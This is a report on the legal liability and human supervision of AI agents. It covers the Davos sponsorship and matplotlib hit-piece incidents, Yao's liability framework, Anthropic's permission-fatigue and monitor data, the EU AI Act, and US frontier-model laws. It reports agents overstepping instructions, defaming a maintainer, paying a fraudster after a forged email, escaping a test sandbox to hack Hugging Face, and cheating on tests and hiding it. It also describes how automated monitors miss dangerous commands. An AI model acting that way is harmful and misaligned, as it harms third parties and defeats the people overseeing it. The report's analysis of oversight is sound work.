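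Inspectors can avoid that problem by examining real work. Fortune reports that a café run by Andon Labs passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities. They assessed the business while it was operating, with whatever permissions and practices it had acquired by then.

A useful retest requires the agent's current notes and permissions, and a test harness in which to run a copy of the agent. The provider of a hosted agent has all of these on its own computers. If the workshop runs the agent itself, the provider can't see the notes. The workshop can see them but probably has nobody who knows how to design the test.

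## Who controls an agent while it runs

Several people and companies control different parts of an agent's work at once, which makes it harder to say who should have prevented a loss than it is with an ordinary product or service. Once a customer takes a kettle home, its maker can't adjust it, switch it off or see what anyone does with it, so the maker answers mainly for the kettle's condition on delivery. A cleaning firm answers mainly for how it does the job each week, because it chooses the cleaners, can change their methods and can call them back.

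### How control divides

When a provider hosts the joinery workshop's purchasing agent, it can replace the model overnight or withdraw it altogether. The workshop, as deployer, decides which accounts the agent can reach and how much it can spend. The office manager gives it the goal. Other firms run the email service, the bank and the suppliers' websites that the agent uses as tools, and any of them can block it. Within these limits the agent picks the steps, such as which supplier to ask and what to promise. Some of this changes if the workshop downloads the model's weights and runs the agent itself:

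| Kind of control | Hosted agent | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing or withdrawing the model | Provider | Workshop |
| Setting permissions and spending limits | Workshop, within the options the provider offers | Workshop |
| Setting the goal | Office manager | Office manager |
| Running the outside tools | Other firms | Other firms |
| Choosing each step | Agent | Agent |
| Keeping the full record | Provider, which may share it | Workshop, if it keeps one |

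A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can fix it for every customer. A company that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old one, because people may have copied the file to other machines. Regulators have the same difficulty. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, authorities enforcing the EU's AI Act can have a system withdrawn or recalled and ask other firms to cut off online access to it. Those powers could stop a hosted agent within hours, but they wouldn't delete a file from the workshop's computer. The workshop may see this as an advantage, since nobody can replace a model it has tested and likes.

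Occasionally one company has nearly all the control over an agent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI after 700 of its agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A company that tests its own agents is provider, deployer and user at once, so there is little doubt about whom to sue. In two incidents from early 2026, responsibility was much less clear.

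### The Davos sponsorship

One January evening, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, and went to bed. The agent ran on Tasklet, a product of another start-up, Shortwave. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the fullest account of what followed.

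Overnight the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and sent them text messages. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it succeeded. But it had also agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship, against Heyneman's instructions. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, though in the end he paid a much smaller sum to attend.

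Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, told the newspaper that people need a way to oversee such systems. He suggested letting a bot draft any number of emails but requiring it to check before sending one. That check would have stopped the sponsorship, and either the provider or the user might have been able to require it. Who was at fault depends on Heyneman's exact words and the settings Tasklet offered him, and the newspaper's account includes neither.

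### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the program faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The volunteers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from, Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

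MJ Rathbun, an agent, responded by publishing an article about Shambaugh. According to his first account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent had looked up his past contributions and searched the internet for his personal information. It accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. It later apologised. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article.

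Shambaugh then studied the agent's public activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. He reports on his website, The Shamblog, that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that no person was typing.

The agent's operator eventually came forward in an anonymous statement, which the AI Incident Database also reproduces. The operator described setting up an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to act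 more professionally and left it running for another six days.

The agent's personality came from a file that called it a "scientific programming God" and included the rule "Don't stand down". Both the agent and its operator could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when that rule had appeared. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had been posing as an agent. These are one victim's estimates, based partly on the agent's long articles, which followed one another too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand.

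### Yao's framework

Yao would have a court look for the step at which an agent left the task that its user had authorised. The framework describes three kinds of relationship between a person and an AI system, divides one of them in two, and matches each with existing American law:

| Relationship | Example | Matching law | Who is likely to be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls every step | A search engine | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
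| Collaborative planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Booking a flight | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, for dangerous means that the user neither controlled nor approved |
| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and the person acts | A lawyer using citations from ChatGPT | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty; the professional if they ignored clear warnings |
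| Autonomous drift: the agent takes up an aim that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the control test, a householder who hires a plumber and lets her decide how to do the work generally isn't liable for her carelessness. The "frolic and detour" rule covers employees who stray from their work. A delivery driver who stops for coffee has made a detour, and his employer remains liable for his driving. If he drives to another city to see a friend, he is on a frolic, and his employer is not liable.

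In both human cases, the victim can sue the plumber or the driver. Nobody can sue an agent, so Yao holds the developer or deployer responsible because they let the agent act without proper limits. That may be sensible policy, but the old rules don't require it. A court wouldn't normally hold the company that made a plumber's tools liable for her mistake.

To decide which relationship applied, a court would put four questions to the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and changes to the system:

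1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally significant?

An unauthorised step that still serves the original aim counts as collaborative planning. If the agent substituted a different aim, the case is drift. A court can classify each stage of an incident separately, so one job may begin as collaborative planning and end as drift.

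Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four design requirements. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get approval before taking it. It must show its sources and its uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice. During long jobs, it must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the logging must keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A judge could check the software for these features without having to decide whether a particular output was reasonable.

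Some programming agents already ask before they run commands or use the network. Yao objects that these checks are based on technical risk, while the legal danger may come from an ordinary-looking message that commits someone to a large payment. Asking permission once at the start does little when an agent runs for weeks. A user who knowingly switches the checks off would bear more of the blame, but Yao wouldn't let a general waiver cover an act such as publishing false accusations.

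### Testing the framework

Yao classes the Davos incident as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. A general request to arrange a speech shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment, so a developer or deployer that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a request for approval might be liable. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent power to sign contracts.

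The answer would be less obvious if Heyneman had written "get me on stage, whatever it takes" and the agent had agreed to a smaller sum, such as a 900-franc registration fee. Yao requires approval for "financially material" actions, but 900 francs is material to some start-ups and not to others. The framework also doesn't determine whether the organisers could have held Heyneman to the deal, which depends on the authority he appeared to have given the agent. And because his loss was purely financial, a product liability claim would probably fail even if the court agreed with Yao about fault.

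The attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. Yao treats the original assignment as collaboration, writing the attack as a move towards drift, and publishing it as a failure to ask for approval. But the agent complained in the article that Shambaugh had rejected its code, so a log might equally show that it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. That would make the attack an unauthorised means to the operator's goal. The classification matters because the operator would owe nothing under the rule for drift, which is odd if they had told the agent not to ask. Yao partly avoids this result by making the operator's liability depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and which warning signs they ignored. This amounts to ordinary negligence, which seems a better guide to the case than the categories.

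A full log could show, for instance, whether the operator wrote "Don't stand down" in the personality file or the agent added it. But the operator has deleted the machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). The agent's own comments are a poor substitute for a log, since in one it claimed to have deployed itself.

When logs are missing, Yao would let a court draw conclusions against whoever controlled them, or require that party to prove it wasn't at fault. This works well against a company that hosts an agent and stands to gain from losing the records. It doesn't help against an anonymous operator, and the AI Incident Database still lists this agent's deployer as unknown. The best surviving evidence came from GitHub, which had no part in building or running the agent and kept its records for other reasons.

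The workshop's $420 theft shows a different gap, because the agent never left its authorised task. Whether it should have asked the manager first depends on which payments count as high-risk. If all of them do, she has to approve every one, but if only payments to changed accounts do, she would have had one request to consider that day. Yao's standard requires a check at high-risk boundaries but leaves designers to work out where those boundaries are.

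### Many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues call this sort of fragmentation a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The AI Act gives different duties to the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer, but those further down the chain are expected to manage risks using what those above them disclose. A company that builds a purchasing agent on somebody else's model may learn too little, or too late, to manage those risks.

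The makers of outside tools can fail to fit any of the Act's main categories. A firm that runs a payment service for agents may be neither a model provider nor a system provider, even though its software determines whether money moves. The Act relies mainly on contracts between such suppliers and the providers of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues want deployers to have the technical means to monitor and override agents, and they want one central body to pool the information already collected under the Act. That body could then discover that the same forged email was deceiving agents across Europe, but pooling the information wouldn't settle who owed the workshop $420.

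*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. This stops a company from taking control of a system while leaving the provider's duties with the original maker. The rule depends on being able to tell who made which change.

California's AB 316 addresses a narrower problem. It stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. As Yao points out, the law therefore removes one defense without dividing liability among the parties. It is also hard to reconcile with Yao's category of drift, in which users escape liability because the agent strayed on its own. A user in California would have to show something more, such as having taken reasonable care.

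Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, went further in remarks that Hennis reports from September 2026, describing agents as tools and resisting the idea that they "break loose". He said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews showed that the systems were following somebody's instructions. That may often be true, but Heyneman's agent went against its instructions.

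Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also places the final responsibility close to the user. He argues that in a chain of services, whoever receives an output decides whether to act on it. The model's provider chooses to answer a prompt, the agent's builder chooses to act on the answer, and the owner chooses to use the agent at all. This is a good argument against blaming the model's provider for everything. But a choice gives someone control only over what they can see, and the workshop that chose to use an agent never had the chance to reject the forged bank details.

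### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

Companies often settle the question in advance through their terms. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that by late November Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes.

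The banks have a reasonable argument. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can look just like the customer, and the customer chose the agent. There is also some weak evidence of a real problem. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* cites an Axios report that some agents had reached accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

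Federal law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, whatever their contract says. This protection generally doesn't cover transfers by a person the consumer gave the means of access to, and it is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. These rules don't cover business accounts, so the workshop would depend much more on its contract with the bank. Its contract with the agent's provider may also limit the provider's liability, in which case the workshop would bear the loss even though it can't change either company's software. The new EU product liability rules bar companies from using such terms against an injured person, but they don't cover lost money.

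### Making the best-placed party pay

An alternative is to make whoever could best have prevented a loss pay for it. In 1972, Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, two legal scholars whom Yao cites, argued that liability should fall on the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

Suppose forged emails cost the average workshop $21 a year. The provider could prevent the thefts by changing its software, at $5 a workshop, while each workshop would have to spend $20 on phone calls to prevent them. If the provider has to pay for thefts, it will spend the $5. If the workshops have to pay, they will make the calls, and 10,000 of them will spend $150,000 a year more than necessary. They could in theory pay the provider to change the software, but they would first have to know the change was possible and agree to ask for it. Contract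 terms tend to favour whoever writes them, who may not be the party that can prevent the loss most cheaply.

The main practical objection is that a court would need to know these costs, which change whenever someone updates the software. Several parties may also need to take care at once. If the provider paid for every theft, the workshop would have less reason to keep its spending limit low or protect its passwords. Courts can divide a loss according to fault, but working out the shares of a model provider, a harness maker, a bank and a customer could easily cost more than $420. For small, common losses, a fixed rule that makes one company pay the customer first and then recover from the others would be cheaper to run, even if it sometimes picked the wrong company.

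The party best placed to prevent losses may also be unable to pay for them. A volunteer who gives away an agent's harness might be able to add an approval step in an afternoon, but could never afford the damage caused by thousands of copies. Yao accepts that compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would serve victims better when the responsible party can't pay.

In Shambaugh's case, the operator was best placed to prevent the harm and needed only to read the article before the agent published it. But the operator is anonymous, so nobody can make them pay for the harm. A fund could compensate Shambaugh without identifying the operator, but it would give other operators no reason to check what their agents write before it is published.

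## Whether people can supervise an agent they cannot watch all the time

A person can read one article in a few minutes before an agent publishes it, but checking everything an agent does could take as long as doing the work, and most people use an agent to save that time. Karnofsky wanted a person to decide before every action, while a firm that hires a bookkeeper usually supervises her as she works and checks the books later. Under either approach, someone has to notice a problem in time to act on it.

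### Four kinds of supervision

The joinery workshop's office manager could approve each of the purchasing agent's actions in advance. She could instead approve a plan, such as a list of the week's purchases, and let the agent carry it out alone. She could watch the agent work and interrupt if something looked wrong, or she could audit its records afterwards.

Her choice matters most for actions she can't undo. If the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, she can move it whenever she finds it, but she can't take back an email that a supplier has read. Many actions are reversible only for a while. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the day it goes out but not two weeks later.

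Approving each action gives a supervisor a chance to stop any irreversible act, if she can recognise the problem from what the agent shows her. If she approves a plan instead, she sees the agent's aims and methods but not what will come up along the way. Heyneman might well have approved a plan to contact people connected with Davos and ask for a speaking slot, since the sponsorship came up only during the negotiations. Watching the agent work is most useful against damage that builds up over many steps, such as the vending agent's discounts, and is little use against a payment that takes two seconds.

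An audit comes too late to stop anything the agent has already done, but it can still prevent harm if enough time passes between a mistake and its consequences. The agent saved the thief's bank details on day 4 and paid him on day 19. If the manager had read the changes to the agent's notes once a week, she would have had two chances to phone the supplier before the payment.

| Kind of supervision | What it can prevent | When it could have stopped the $420 theft |
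|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Irreversible acts, if the request reveals the problem | Day 19, if the request showed that the bank details were new |
| Approving a plan | Bad aims and methods | Probably never, since "pay the glue supplier" looks right |
| Watching and interrupting | Damage that builds up gradually | Day 4, if she was watching when the agent saved the details |
| Auditing afterwards | Repeated mistakes, and mistakes that haven't yet had an effect | Any audit between day 4 and day 19 |

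### What people do when an agent asks permission

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which can study how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, as users stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

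Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but they seem to read plans more closely than single commands.

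Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed the permission checks or told it to stop asking about some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A law that required approval for every action would therefore also have to stop customers from turning off the permission checks.

Even people who read a request may trust it too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system despite signs that it is wrong. To measure something close to it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Only the text had changed, so approving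 the request did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so the workshop's manager might be more careful with her firm's money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the testers had as little to lose at the beginning as at the end.

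### More freedom, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long people let Claude Code work before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic collected these figures before Claude Code stopped asking for most approvals by default, so today's stretches are probably longer.

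Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were moving from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction. We also can't tell from the rate of interruptions whether people stepped in at the right moments. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these interruptions seem to have been about helping the agent finish its work rather than preventing harm.

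Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when an agent can recognise that it is unsure. The purchasing agent had no reason to hesitate on day 19, because its notes listed the thief's account number as a fact.

A second dataset covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. People therefore seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where the work is harder to follow.

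Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The evidence on approvals supports that, but the evidence that watching works better is weaker and comes mostly from programmers, who can test whether an agent's code works. The workshop's manager can't test a payment before it goes out.

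### Whether users can see and stop their agents

Supervision also requires software that shows what the agent is doing and lets someone stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but found none for four others, including IBM's watsonx, even though these four run by themselves. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. To stop one faulty purchasing agent, a firm might also have to shut down the agent that answers its customers.

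Users could often see little of what the agents did. Ten agents gave a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and five let users watch critical steps live. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in until the task was over. Others asked for approval only at risky points, such as logging in or paying.

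Staufer and colleagues relied mainly on public documents and didn't test the agents, so some agents may have controls that their developers haven't described. Developers have also had most of a year to change their products. But a small business choosing an agent must rely on much the same documents, and it can't plan how to stop an agent if the instructions don't explain how.

### The overseer in European law

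Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that stops it in a safe state. Under the Article, overseers must also keep the danger of automation bias in mind.

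Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the workshop had its agent rank applicants for a joiner's job, which the Act classes as a high-risk use, the office manager would need to know enough to question the ranking and have the power to overrule it. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties don't apply yet.

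Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to run largely without people. A firm that uses an agent instead of hiring a clerk is unlikely to pay someone to watch the agent. It may name the office manager as overseer and leave the rest of her job unchanged, in which case nobody actually supervises the agent.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but not constant attention. It requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must normally confirm each match. Other deployers may combine approvals, monitoring and audits as they see fit.

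The greater difficulty is that nobody has settled how much supervision is enough. Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The technical standard meant to explain Article 14 was still a confidential draft. They argue that any such standard will have to address the gap in oversight when a system takes many steps on its own.

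### Choosing what to check

One way to narrow that gap is to save a person's attention for the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a month would need approval for eight of them. A purchasing agent would need more, because it sends emails and makes payments, but its manager would still have far fewer requests to read than if every call needed approval.

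An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four copies of Claude Code at once and checks on them when he needs to, but he reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

Fewer requests may not be enough. Even early in a session, before they had seen many requests, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The request also has to make the danger visible. Saving a new bank account in the notes is easy to undo, so a rule about irreversible acts would let it pass on day 4. The harness would then have to record where the account number came from, keep that record for fifteen days, and show it to the manager when the payment came up.

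Software can also do most of the checking. In the "auto mode" that Claude Code now uses by default for many customers, a separate program examines each proposed action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the program caught the mismatch.

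In the study with professional testers, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. These numbers don't measure how many harmless commands the check would block, which matters because a program that blocked every command would score 100%.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that this check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That is a high rate for actions that could destroy a company's records. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. For the worst cases, it may be safer not to give the agent access at all, so that no tired person or imperfect program has to catch the mistake.

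### What gets in the way of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects the practical obstacles that experts raised but does not measure how common each one is. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total.

Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with fast, complex agent activity, and long tasks are especially expensive to monitor. Records are often scattered across systems. In the workshop's case, the forged email would be in the mail company's records, the copied account number in the agent's notes and the payment in the bank's records, so someone would have to put all three together to see the theft. Collecting the records in one place would help but could expose private information about staff and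 suppliers.

Participants also lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. They disagreed about basic matters, such as who should monitor, how often, and how to divide the work between people and software. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another pointed out that it was unclear what to do once a monitor found something.

Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Suppose one of the purchasing agent's 1,000 monthly steps is dangerous, and a monitor catches 89% of dangerous steps but also flags 1% of safe ones. The manager would get about ten false alarms a month and, in most months, one real warning. Spending five minutes on each would take her less than an hour a month, which is manageable. A firm with 100 such agents would get about 1,000 false alarms a month, which would take more than 80 hours to check, and its staff would be tempted to dismiss warnings unread.

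### Agents that accept being stopped

Someone who spots a problem in time still needs the agent to stop. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, requires Microsoft's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The code is meant to guide the development of these models from 2027 onwards (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

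Under the second rule in Microsoft's draft, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database should have reported that its credentials didn't work and stopped. If the workshop's agent needed $900 of timber while the manager was away, it would have to leave the timber unordered rather than split the purchase into two $450 orders.

The drawback of such a rule is that an agent that gives up easily leaves more work for people. The rule can also be hard to apply. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job, which is useful if the new way avoids the danger. Splitting the timber order would also get the job done, but it would defeat the purpose of the $500 limit. To tell the two apart, an agent has to understand why the restriction exists, or else stop and ask.

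Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably its models would follow it. A stop control is more dependable if it works regardless of what the model does. For example, the harness can stop calling the model, or the workshop can cancel the agent's access to the bank.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause damage. If the manager halts the purchasing agent after it has cancelled one glue order but before it has placed the next, the workshop will run out of glue. So she needs a list of the tasks the agent has left unfinished, as well as a stop button.

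## Whether duties should attach to release, operation or the developer

A provider might not build a stop button for the workshop unless a customer or the law requires one. A law that requires one has to specify whom it binds and when the duty begins. Lawyers call the fact that brings a duty into force its trigger.

A car manufacturer must check that a new model meets safety rules before selling it, and an owner who drives the car must keep it roadworthy. By contrast, the largest banks face the strictest examinations whatever they sell. Releasing an AI agent could require testing, documentation and warnings. Operating one could require monitoring, record-keeping, incident response and the power to stop the agent. The developer's size, or the capability of its models, could trigger requirements for published safety plans and outside audits.

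### Laws that start from the developer

California, New York and Illinois have all started by placing duties on the developer. California's SB 53, signed into law on September 29, 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It reserves the heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

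A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Only three kinds of contribution count: giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping control.

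SB 53 also attaches duties to release. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include their risk assessments in that report. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the other two laws.

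| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | The same | The same |
| Normal time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
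| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

The Illinois reporting time comes from Particle.news' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which describes the version of the bill that the legislature passed. A company that becomes a large developer after the audits begin will have 90 days to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that auditors must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report of each audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot sue under the law.

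Europe's voluntary code for the most capable models contains a similar duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees its risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work.

Thresholds based on computing power and revenue are easy to apply because a company knows both figures. Gardhouse and colleagues add that nobody has to predict what customers will use a system for, but they object that laws that use these thresholds may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies develop or deploy. California's legislators partly conceded this in their law's opening findings, where they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies' models might pose catastrophic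 risks in future.

A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report critical incidents and publish the short report, though it doesn't need a framework. A company that builds a harness around another company's model generally has no duties under these laws, because it didn't train the model. The person who ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, used models from several companies and would also fall outside these laws.

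Defenders can reply that the model's developer remains covered, so its safeguards protect the customers of every small firm that rents the model. That is a good answer for dangers in the model itself, such as knowledge of how to make weapons, but a poor one when the danger comes from a carelessly built harness with access to a bank account.

The number of models above the training threshold will also grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold stays where it is, laws written for a few leading companies will gradually cover many ordinary ones. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

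### Harm before release

Duties that begin at release come too late if an agent does harm while its developer is still testing it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

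Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 eventually took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

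OpenAI was not supplying these agents to a customer, so a duty to test before sale or to warn buyers would have required nothing of the company at that point. Stricter testing rules could increase this risk, because developers often test whether an agent can carry out an attack by letting it try. A law that requires such tests should therefore also require developers to contain them.

An operational duty would have applied from the first test run if the law counted a developer's own tests as operation. OpenAI would then have needed to watch the agents, be able to stop them, and keep records the agents couldn't alter.

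Laws that place duties on the developer can also cover internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Its duty to report incidents is much narrower. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk.

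A break-in that injured nobody would probably be reportable only under the rule on deception. That rule covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's test was about hacking rather than deceit, which favours reporting. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a company could easily dispute.

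### The liability debate in Washington

The Hugging Face break-in was the main example at the September hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies had by then disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside organisations, including government websites.

The day before the hearing, its chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, announced a bill under which AI companies would have to answer for designing their systems recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced legislation that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

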